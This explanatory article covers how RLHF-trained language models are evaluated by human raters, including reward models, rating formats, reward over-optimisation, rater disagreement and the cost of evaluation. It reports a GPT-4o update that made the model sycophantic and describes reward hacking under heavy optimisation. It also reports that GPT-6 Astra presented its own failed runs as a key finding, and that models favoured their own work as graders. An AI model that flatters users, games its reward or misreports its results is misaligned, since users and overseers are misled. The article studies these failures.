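# Human evaluation of language models trained with reinforcement learning: its cost, rater disagreement and use as a reference standard

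## How do people evaluate a language model trained with reinforcement learning?

In human evaluation of a language model, people called raters read the model's responses and record how good they are. Raters may be crowdworkers, contractors at a data company, specialists such as doctors or programmers, or ordinary users of a chatbot. Companies and researchers rely on raters while they train a model, and again afterwards to check whether the training worked.

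A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it answers a request by producing a likely continuation, which is often not what the person wanted. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced a list of further requests for stories. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model towards responses that people prefer.

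### Training on human feedback

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, is an early and well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps for training the models.

1. Demonstrations. Raters wrote the response they would want to see to a prompt (the text a user types in). The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts.
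2. Comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, raters put several of the models' responses in order from best to worst. The researchers used these orderings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single number, the reward.
3. Reinforcement learning. The language model wrote responses to some 31,000 further prompts, with no rater involved. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring responses became more likely.

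The difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt gives the predicted probability that a rater prefers one to the other. If the rewards are r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal rewards give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Because only differences matter, a reward of 3 has no meaning without the reward of another response to compare it with.

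The third step trains the language model to maximise predicted approval, and the prediction has flaws. If this training goes far enough, the model finds responses that score well without being any better. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's behaviour moved away from what it was after step one.

Some reinforcement learning uses no human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a computer checks the response and supplies the reward, for example when a mathematics problem has a known answer or code must pass a set of tests. *Lecture 1*, an overview on the website of the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, lists this method alongside preference training as part of how developers now complete a model's training. Checking the final answer does not show whether the explanation was clear or the tone suitable,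 so people still need to read the responses of models trained this way.

### The same judgement, used twice

When a rater chooses between two responses, the choice may provide training data or help evaluate a finished model, and the screen can look identical in both cases. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a chatbot that shows a user two responses and asks which is better. The company may train future models on the answer or only use it to compare its existing models.

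Reinforcement learning makes a model do more of whatever raters reward, including things they reward by mistake. If similar raters then evaluate the model, they will count those mistakes as improvements. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge, giving several possible answers to simple questions that had only one. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what is known. Raters who had absorbed that instruction would have had difficulty noticing that the model hedged too much.

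*SpecEval* (2025) recounts a larger case, in which an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them. This went against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Those ratings would have been a poor way to detect the problem because they had helped cause it.

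When the same kind of rater supplies the training feedback and evaluates the model, the evaluation still has some value. A good score shows that training produced responses this kind of rater likes. It is evidence that the responses are also true, safe or useful only to the extent that raters can judge those qualities.

### What raters record

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can leave a full glass bottle of water in the freezer overnight. Response A reads: "No. Water expands as it freezes and will probably crack the glass." Response B reads: "Great question, and smart of you to check first! Water shrinks when it freezes, so your bottle will be fine. Stand it upright and let it thaw slowly in the morning." Response B is longer and friendlier than Response A, but its answer is wrong.

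In a **pairwise comparison** the rater says which response is better, here A. Many interfaces also have the rater record by how much. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale, used in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Anthropic's researchers still reduced the eight points to A or B before they trained a reward model. The judgement is purely relative, so the rater would have picked a winner even if both responses had promised that the bottle would survive.

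A **ranking** extends pairwise comparison to more than two responses. Given two more responses, C ("It might break") and D ("Yes"), a rater might order the four A, C, D, B. This ranking contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine responses contains 36, which is why Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters four to nine responses at a time.

With a **Likert rating**, the rater scores each response separately on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. Response A might get a 6 and response B a 2. Unlike a comparison, this can show that every response to a prompt was poor. It is also harder for the rater, who has to decide what a 6 means and apply that standard consistently. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary information.

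In **yes/no error marking**, raters answer specific questions instead of giving an overall verdict. They mark that only B contains a false statement and that both responses address the question. The marks identify the fault in B but leave open how much it should count against the friendly tone.

**Rubric scoring** sets the weights in advance. A rubric for the freezer question might give four points for the right verdict, three for the reason, two for a practical suggestion such as leaving space at the top of the bottle, and one for clear writing. A would earn eight of the ten points and B would earn one. Rubrics can also record why people prefer one response to another. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues' *CoVal* (2026), an OpenAI project, paired a crowd's rankings of responses to prompts on contested subjects with written criteria. Scores computed from the criteria predicted rankings that had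 not been used to produce those scores.

In **public voting**, the users are the raters. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' responses and vote for one or declare a tie. Elsewhere, users click a thumb up or down on a single response. Users know what they meant by their own questions, which a hired rater can only guess. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, so they could easily vote for an incorrect response.

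### InstructGPT in 2022

OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT combined several of these formats. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers first gave candidates a screening test to check, among other things, whether they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and ranked responses in a similar order.

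The roughly 3,200 test prompts came from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. Raters had to use the prompt alone to infer what each customer wanted. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred one model's response to another's. For most comparisons, the team used the largest model from step one, trained only on demonstrations, as the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the range.

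Raters also gave each response a score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions, including whether the response failed to follow the instruction, made something up, gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected group or was "inappropriate for customer assistant". The researchers dropped an earlier question about whether a response was potentially harmful because it made raters speculate about how someone might eventually use the text.

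Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, partly because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. When the researchers added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt to improve its answers, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71 ± 4%. Size mattered less than training, since raters preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

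The answers to the yes/no questions helped explain the win rate. On tasks where the response should draw only on the supplied text, such as summarization, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also followed explicit constraints, such as a length limit, more often. Most of the other faults on the list were too rare for the team to tell the models apart.

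Raters who had produced InstructGPT's training data also judged its outputs, which could bias the evaluation. The team told them to put helpfulness first when producing the data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It also recruited a second group who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 individuals. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and to save money the team had most comparisons judged by only one person each.

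Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their result was limited in scope, because they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group of paid workers. These workers followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written, and they agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons.

### Project Lily in 2026

Four years later the work was much the same, but on a far larger scale. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) describes leaked documents from an OpenAI programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. Each contractor reads what the user typed, summarises what they think the user is asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) adds that contractors review four responses to each prompt. They mark at least three passages in every response, give a reason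 for each mark, and score the response from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly open to improvement).

The written summary addresses a weakness of the 2022 design by recording how the rater understood the request, so a colleague can catch a misreading. Reviewers also see more context, because some prompts come with a summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for before, though not their username.

Style matters a lot in the guidance. In the definition Cox quotes, an excellent response grasps the user's intent, helps accurately, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Reviewers also look out for sycophancy, condescension, stray emojis and any hint that the chatbot has a personal life. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) gives "as a chef, I like to..." as a forbidden phrase. Tech Times UK also reports that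 reviewers do not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, which suggests that other teams check the facts. A 7 from Project Lily therefore mostly reflects the reviewer's judgement of understanding and style. Response B might lose more for its opening flattery than for its physics if the reviewer did not know what ice does to glass.

One reviewer complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted each other. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, and that a second layer of reviewers checks the work of the first, partly to catch people who use a chatbot to do it. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst.

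Companies other than OpenAI also have people review chats. Anthropic has confirmed that it does so for users who switch the setting on, and Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people read some saved chats, as Constantin reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

### Reliability and validity

Ratings like these can be unreliable or invalid, and a bathroom scale illustrates the difference. Suppose a person weighs 70 kg, and one scale reads 73 kg every time they step on it. That scale is reliable, because repeating the measurement gives the same result, but it is not valid, because the result is not the person's weight. Another scale reads 66, 74, 71 and 69 kg. It is unreliable, and a single reading can be off by as much as 4 kg, but the average of the four readings is exactly 70 kg.

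The reliability of a human evaluation is how far its result stays the same with other raters or on another day, and its validity is how far the ratings capture the quality it was meant to measure. A contractor who clicks at random makes the result less reliable, and using more raters per response reduces that effect. If most raters favor flattering responses, adding more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. For example, if ten raters all choose response B on the freezer question today and again next month, their judgments are perfectly reliable even though B is the wrong choice.

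Validity also depends on the purpose. Those ten votes for B would be a good measure of which response people like, but a poor measure of which response is correct. The InstructGPT study tested reliability with a second group of raters, who also preferred the new model. Validity was harder to test because the ratings were meant to capture whether a response did what the customer had wanted, and the customers did not do the rating.

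## Why is human judgement the reference standard?

A reference standard, or gold standard, is a measurement against which people check other measurements. For example, a technician can check a bathroom scale by putting a certified 10 kg weight on it. For language models, the reference standard is usually human judgement. A researcher who invents an automatic score for chatbot responses will normally test how closely it matches human raters' scores.

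Three arguments support this arrangement, and they differ in strength.

The **definition argument** is that some qualities are defined by how people respond. If nine out of ten users prefer response A, then A is the response most of those ten prefer, and no other measurement could show otherwise. The ten may be unrepresentative, or one may have clicked the wrong button, but the remedy is to ask more people or to ask more carefully.

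The **detection argument** is that people notice some failures that existing automatic measures miss, such as a paragraph that does not follow from the one before it, or a good answer to a question the user did not ask. The argument would no longer hold if better measures caught these failures.

The **convention argument** is that human judgement is the reference standard because researchers validate automatic measures against it. Starace and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the grader in *PaperBench*, a test of whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. They considered it "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge" because it scored 0.83 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. In *QQJ*, Veysi, Shamsinejadbabaki and colleagues (2026) ranked several automatic measures by their correlation with experts' ratings, where 1 means that the measure and the experts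 put the responses in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. BLEU and ROUGE, older measures that count the words a response shares with a human-written text, reached 0.31. The researchers' own method, in which a language model applies an expert-written rubric, reached 0.78.

Veysi and colleagues also assert that human judgement is the most reliable way to assess qualities such as coherence and factuality. Correlation with expert ratings cannot test that claim, because the measure that agrees most with the experts scores highest, even when they are wrong. If the experts had all liked the friendly but false response about the bottle in the freezer, a measure that correctly marked it down would have scored lower. The convention is useful because it lets researchers compare measures against a common standard. But it gives no independent reason to trust that standard, so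 the case for human judgement rests on the other two arguments.

### Coherence

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project that preceded InstructGPT, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Their raters scored coherence from 1 to 7, defined as how easy a summary is to read on its own. Ease of reading is a fact about readers, so the definition argument applies to it. Coherence also includes logical consistency, which does not depend on readers. An email that sets a meeting for Tuesday in its first line and Thursday in its last contradicts itself even if no reader notices.

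The detection argument was strong when the only alternatives to human raters were measures like ROUGE, which count shared words. Such a count cannot distinguish "Ana lent Ben money" from "Ben lent Ana money". Stiennon and colleagues found that when two summaries came from models trained only to imitate human writing, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one that raters preferred about 57% of the time. When both came from better models, trained on human feedback, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

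The team's reward models did much better. The researchers swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries, and their larger reward model scored the original above the altered copy 97% of the time. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, the same model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. But the model was clearly biased towards longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. So by 2020 an automatic measure could already match people at catching some errors of sense, and the argument that human judges are needed to detect errors depended on the kind of error.

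The standard in this project was partly a convention, in that the researchers' own judgement was the final check. They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments" and hired raters because they could not make every comparison themselves. In an earlier project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor, so this time the team trained its raters and kept checking that they agreed with the researchers. In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred the summaries of the smaller model trained on feedback to those written by Reddit users, which is a problem for any measure that treats the human-written text as the ideal.

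### Appropriateness

The definition argument fits appropriateness better than it fits coherence. "Great question!" is a harmless way to begin an answer about freezing water, but a bad way to begin a reply to someone who wants to cancel a dead parent's phone contract, because of how that person would take it. The reactions that count are those of the user and others in the same position. Hired raters have to imagine those reactions, so the argument supports relying on hired raters only to the extent that they imagine them correctly.

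People can also detect problems that simple measures miss. For example, a list of forbidden words will catch swearing but not misplaced cheerfulness. Whether a language model can catch it depends on how well LLM judges (language models that rate responses) match people.

By convention, the company often makes the final decision about what counts as a good response. A Project Lily reviewer who closely follows the style guidance is partly reporting OpenAI's view of good manners. A high score therefore shows that a response met the company's standard, which might differ from the one users would have chosen.

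### Value alignment

Value alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour accords with human values. That could mean the values people have or the values they ought to have, and the definition argument covers only the first. Asking people is a reasonable way to find out what they value. But suppose most raters in some country think a wife should need her husband's permission to open a bank account. A model that agrees will get high ratings there. We can learn from those ratings that the model shares the raters' view, but not whether the view is right.

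Some philosophers think that what people ought to value depends on human attitudes, usually the ones people would hold if they were well informed and had thought the matter through. A score that a contractor gives after reading for a few minutes is at best weak evidence of those attitudes.

A model's values are harder to detect than its tone. A rater can recognise a bigoted joke but cannot tell from one polite reply whether the model would deceive its user during a long task with nobody watching. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that a false statement in a summary is easy to catch by reading the original post, but they expected more capable systems to make subtler and more serious mistakes.

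Using human judgement as the final standard does not settle whose judgement to use when people disagree about values. Stiennon and colleagues thought that researchers' own labels would probably be the wrong gold standard for tasks where this happens. They recommended that groups affected by the technology help to define good behaviour and that developers hire raters from those groups. This is a fairer way to choose raters, but those raters can still be wrong about what is right.

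### Why a reward model cannot certify the model trained against it

A reward model costs very little to run, and it can agree with raters about as often as they agree with each other. On news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, while raters matched one another's 66.9% of the time. But a reward model's scores are an unreliable measure of the finished language model, because training has already selected responses that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they deserve it.

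Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good summaries of a post. The reward model scores them with random errors that average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring summary is the one with the largest error in its favour, and on average it will look about 2.5 points better than it is. The formula that turns a difference in rewards into a predicted preference then predicts that a rater will prefer it to a typical summary 92% of the time. The true figure is 50%, because the summaries are equally good.

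Reinforcement learning repeatedly selects for outputs that score well, so it exploits systematic errors in the scoring as well as random ones. If a reward model overrates friendly openings, training produces more of them and the average reward rises. Scoring the finished model with the same reward model repeats the error. A useful check has to come from a source whose errors the training has not been able to exploit. New human ratings meet that condition best when they come from people unlike those who supplied the training data.

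### The over-optimisation experiment

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a language model could be pushed in this way. During reinforcement learning, each summary *y* of a post *x* earned the total reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π_RL is the probability that the model in training writes that summary, and π_SFT is the probability that the starting model, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, writes it. If training has made a summary 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, while reducing β lets it change much more to raise its score. The researchers trained a range of models with different values of β, then asked raters to compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones.

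Under light optimisation against the reward model, raters liked the summaries more than before. Under heavier optimisation, their preference for the summaries fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually, higher scores from the reward model went with summaries that raters liked less. Optimising for ROUGE had a similar result, except that quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. For that comparison the team used best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N summaries and keeps the one with the highest score.

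The experiment used an early version of the reward model and one kind of short text, so the turning point could be different for other systems. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, also at OpenAI, studied how the turning point changes. Human ratings for so many models would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

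Under best-of-N selection, the large reward model's score followed a curve of the form d(a − bd), where d measures how far selection has moved the output from the original language model's, and a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. The score rises until d reaches a/2b, then falls. It improved more when the small reward model had more parameters or was trained on more comparisons. This reproduced the rise and fall seen in 2020 under controlled conditions, but the reference standard was itself a model. The curves show how a small reward model's scores diverge from a large one's, and the large one's scores could diverge from human judgement in a different pattern.

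### Facts, proofs and programs

The definition argument does not apply to factual truth. Water expands when it freezes whether or not raters agree that it does, and anyone can settle a dispute about this by freezing a bottle of water. Raters can still help to detect factual errors, but when a rater looks up a claim in a physics textbook, the reference is the textbook rather than the rater's judgement.

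In mathematics, a proof checker can replace human judgement as the reference standard. One such program, Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. Under this standard, mathematicians' confidence in an argument does not count as a proof if they cannot get Lean to accept it. People still have to judge whether the statement they gave the checker matches what they meant.

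Developers test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. These tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A program may sort every list in the test set but crash when a user gives it an empty list.

Some evaluations use people's performance on a task, rather than their ratings, as the reference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help, as the gold standard for helpfulness. If a user enjoys the conversation but then fails the task, the result counts as a failure. Because these studies are slow and expensive, AISI also has a cheaper method that automatically scores the instructions a model gives against guidance written by experts.

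Models may also do best on the tasks that can be checked automatically. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that AI agents perform best on "easy-and-cheap-to-verify" software tasks that need few new ideas. It also quotes METR, which measures what AI agents can do, as suggesting that agents do well on one coding benchmark because its tasks have precise, checkable specifications, or because companies already train on similar tasks. If either explanation is right, results on checkable tasks will overstate how well models do on other tasks.

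### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses both benchmarks, or standard tests, and human judgement. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The group also has models attempt its staff's work and grades the results by hand. This practice began with *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which AI agents failed every task the researcher Anson Ho set them. Ho argued for more subjective grading of realistic tasks because benchmarks kept running into the same bottlenecks.

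Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round in October 2026, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored each model by the share of rubric items it met, where the items were the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work included in that average. The models may have met the easier items and missed the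 harder ones, so 65% does not mean that they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

A human grader can catch mistakes that a check for completed work could miss. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A check for completed work could have passed the report because the experiment had run and the report had a result. Recognising the mistake required someone to ask why the answers were missing.

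In November Epoch published a further round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which again found that none of six models met the standard for employees. Hand grading gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a gap of 17 points. Yet the two were roughly level at the top of the benchmark index, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two Claude models, however, reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

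Part of that gap could come from the choice of tasks. With only 11 tasks, as in October, one or two unusual results can move an average by several points. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered, such as basic chart-making, which keeps the averages down. The standard is also a single employer's. The definition argument supports it only for what Epoch itself publishes, and another organisation might weigh the same faults differently. The Remote Labor Index uses a broader set of freelance projects, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's.

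Hong also found that the models ranked their own output above better work by people. If Epoch had used them as graders, they would have given the better work lower scores.

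## What does human evaluation cost?

A simple formula gives the approximate cost of a human evaluation:

cost = (items × raters per item × time per judgement × hourly rate) + recruitment + training + review + vendor margin

An item is one thing to judge, such as a pair of responses to the same prompt. The part in brackets is what raters earn for judging. Its terms multiply, so doubling both the number of items and the amount of reading per item quadruples rater pay.

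The number of items depends on how small a difference the evaluation has to detect and how many separate questions it covers. If a company wants to know which of two models is better in each of ten languages, it needs ten sets of comparisons and raters who can read each language. It also needs new comparisons for every version of a model, because the old ratings describe responses that the new version might not give. Preference data used for training goes out of date for the same reason. Lambert explains that it works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, and Meta collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

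Having three raters judge each item instead of one triples the total cost of paying raters. That can be worthwhile when the verdict on each item matters, but spending the money on new prompts usually helps more in finding out which model is better on average.

The time needed for each judgement varies widely. A rater who knows that water expands when it freezes can take less than a minute to compare two short answers about why a glass bottle of water breaks in the freezer. Checking every claim in a long medical answer could take an hour. Transcripts from agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, can take even longer to read. At the same hourly rate, a comparison that takes an hour costs twelve times as much in rater pay as one that takes five minutes.

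The other costs are partly fixed, so they matter most for small evaluations. Lambert describes a fairly small contract for preference data, worth about $500,000, in which the data company delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than the later ones, while the two sides are still working out what they want from raters. Buyers may also have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

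### Advertised pay

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour for AI training work on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. This work includes writing prompts and model answers as well as rating responses. A survey by the company HireArt, cited by the recruiting blog Pin, put pay for programmers who compare pairs of responses at about $50 to $65.

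Rates differ more between platforms than between fields. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives each platform's median advertised rate, and these are the lowest and highest in four fields in early December 2026:

| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 an hour | $180 an hour |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
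| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

The gap exists partly because platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Some individual advertisements offer even more. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

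### What raters earn

Advertised rates can give a misleading idea of what people earn because they don't show how many hours of work are available. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and its website gave an average of $86 (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*). In May, two of its engineers wrote that it was paying more than $14 million a week to more than 30,000 active contractors (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026, *When you go from $2 million a month*). That is roughly $470 each a week, or about five and a half hours of work at $86 an hour, so many contractors must either have worked very little or earned well below the average rate.

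Pay is much lower further down the market. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers by the union and the campaign group TechEquity. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, or $22,620 a year. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for that time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight unpaid effectively earns $11.76 an hour.

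In a union's survey of data workers, more than half of those with a time allowance for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A company can save money by cutting training and time per judgement, but the ratings may get worse. The survey may have attracted workers with grievances, and its respondents did other kinds of data work as well as rating chatbots.

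Well-paid raters also do unpaid work. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker reports filling out ten applications and spending 20 unpaid hours on tests before getting a first contract in September 2025. If that contract had provided 20 hours of work at $150 an hour, the worker would have averaged $75 an hour, including the time spent on tests.

Contracts can also end without warning. Josh Dzieza spoke with dozens of these workers for a feature in The Verge. A Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes Katya, a former journalist who joined a Mercor project with hundreds of others. They wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and then other workers reviewed it. The project paused two days after Katya started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been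 saving up the first and last months' rent she needed to move into a flat.

### What the laboratory pays

A model's developer pays more for human evaluation than the rater receives. According to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old's AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, Mercor's contractors get 60 to 70% of what it bills, so an hour for which the rater earns $50 would cost the developer between $71 and $83. Prolific, a site where researchers recruit study participants, adds a fee to participants' pay. According to its *What is your pricing?*, the fee is 42.857% of that pay for companies and a third for universities and non-profits. A company therefore spends $100 for participants to receive $70, which matches the upper figure for Mercor.

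Hornstein reported in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, overwhelmingly from developers of AI models. This money bought training data as well as evaluations, so the figure doesn't show how much developers spend on evaluation alone.

### The cost of one judgement

The cheapest judgements cost a few cents each. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how prompt wording affects a model's score, three students marked whether models' answers were correct. Together they produced 10,800 labels. Each student worked for about six hours and received a $75 gift card, so a label cost about two cents and took about six seconds. That speed was possible only because the students had the right answers in front of them.

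A comparison that takes five minutes costs far more than one of the students' labels. Prolific requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour and recommends $12 or more. At $12 an hour, five minutes costs $1, or $1.43 with the fee Prolific charges companies. At the median rate for AI training work, $50 an hour, the rater earns $4.17, which is 200 times the pay for one of the students' labels.

Paying by the task can discourage careful work. Prolific pays everyone who completes a study the same amount, however long they take. If the reward is $1 for a task that should take five minutes, a rater who spends ten minutes checking the facts earns $6 an hour, and one who guesses in a minute earns $60. Prolific tells participants that its check on low pay uses the median completion time, so it won't detect the careful rater's low wage if most people are quick.

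### How many comparisons does it take?

Suppose a company has a new version of its chatbot and wants to know whether raters prefer it to the old one. If the two are equally good, the new version will win 50% of comparisons on average, but in any one evaluation it could win 52% or 47% by luck. The company needs enough comparisons to tell a real improvement from luck.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard approximation for the number of comparisons:

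n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / 4δ²

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. z₁ depends on how often the company is willing to announce a difference when there isn't one. If that is 5% of the time, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test, which can also detect whether the new version is worse. z₂ depends on the power, the probability of detecting a real difference. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

If the true win rate is 55%, δ is 0.05, and the formula gives 2.80² / 0.01, or 784 comparisons. With 784 comparisons, luck typically moves the measured win rate by about 1.8 percentage points. The company would announce an improvement if the measured win rate were at least 53.5%, which is 1.96 times 1.8 points above 50%. A model with a true win rate of 55% will reach that threshold about 80% of the time.

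At five minutes each, 784 comparisons take about 65 hours, and at $50 an hour the raters earn about $3,300. If the company also trains 20 raters for two hours each, which costs $2,000, and has a fifth of the comparisons repeated as a check, which costs about $650, the total is just over $5,900. If it hires the raters through a vendor that keeps 35% of what it bills, the total rises to about $9,100, nearly three times the pay for the original comparisons.

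The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of δ, so small differences take many more comparisons to detect. Detecting a true win rate of 60% would take 196 comparisons, a quarter as many as for 55%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own medical answers, calculated that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power would take about 114 observations, while detecting a 55% win rate with the same power would take about 1,051.

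Many comparisons between models need few votes. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 votes on Chatbot Arena, not counting ties. In the median pair, one model won 82% of the votes, a difference that 26 votes would detect with 90% power. But in six of the pairs the winner got 60% or less, and a typical pair in this group needed about 500 votes. Pairs with a clear winner also tended to attract more votes, so close contests may be more common overall than in this sample. A contest between two versions of a company's own model will probably be close.

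An evaluation that is too small will often miss a real difference between models. With 200 comparisons, the company would detect a true win rate of 55% only about 29% of the time. Lee points out that finding no difference often means the evaluation was too small, not that the models are equally good.

### How disagreement raises the bill

The calculation so far treats 55% as the share of judgements the new version would win if the company asked enough raters. Suppose instead that each pair has a right answer and the new version is better in 55% of pairs. If raters sometimes choose wrongly, the evaluation needs to be larger.

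The size of the effect depends on how often raters make mistakes, which the company can estimate from how often they agree. Suppose each rater chooses the wrong response with probability e, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². If they agree on 73% of pairs, as the InstructGPT raters did, e is about 0.16.

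With 16% of judgements wrong, the new version gets credit for 84% of the pairs where it is better and 16% of the pairs where it is worse. Its measured win rate is 0.55 × 0.84 + 0.45 × 0.16, or about 53.4%. This is about a third closer to 50% than the true rate of 55%, so the company needs about 1,700 comparisons instead of 784, and rater pay rises from about $3,300 to about $7,100.

A shortcut for this calculation is to multiply the number of comparisons by 1 / (2A − 1), where A is the share of pairs on which raters agree. The factor is about 3.3 at 65% agreement, 2.2 at 73% and 1.7 at 80%.

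The result rests on several assumptions, and the bill changes a lot if they are wrong.

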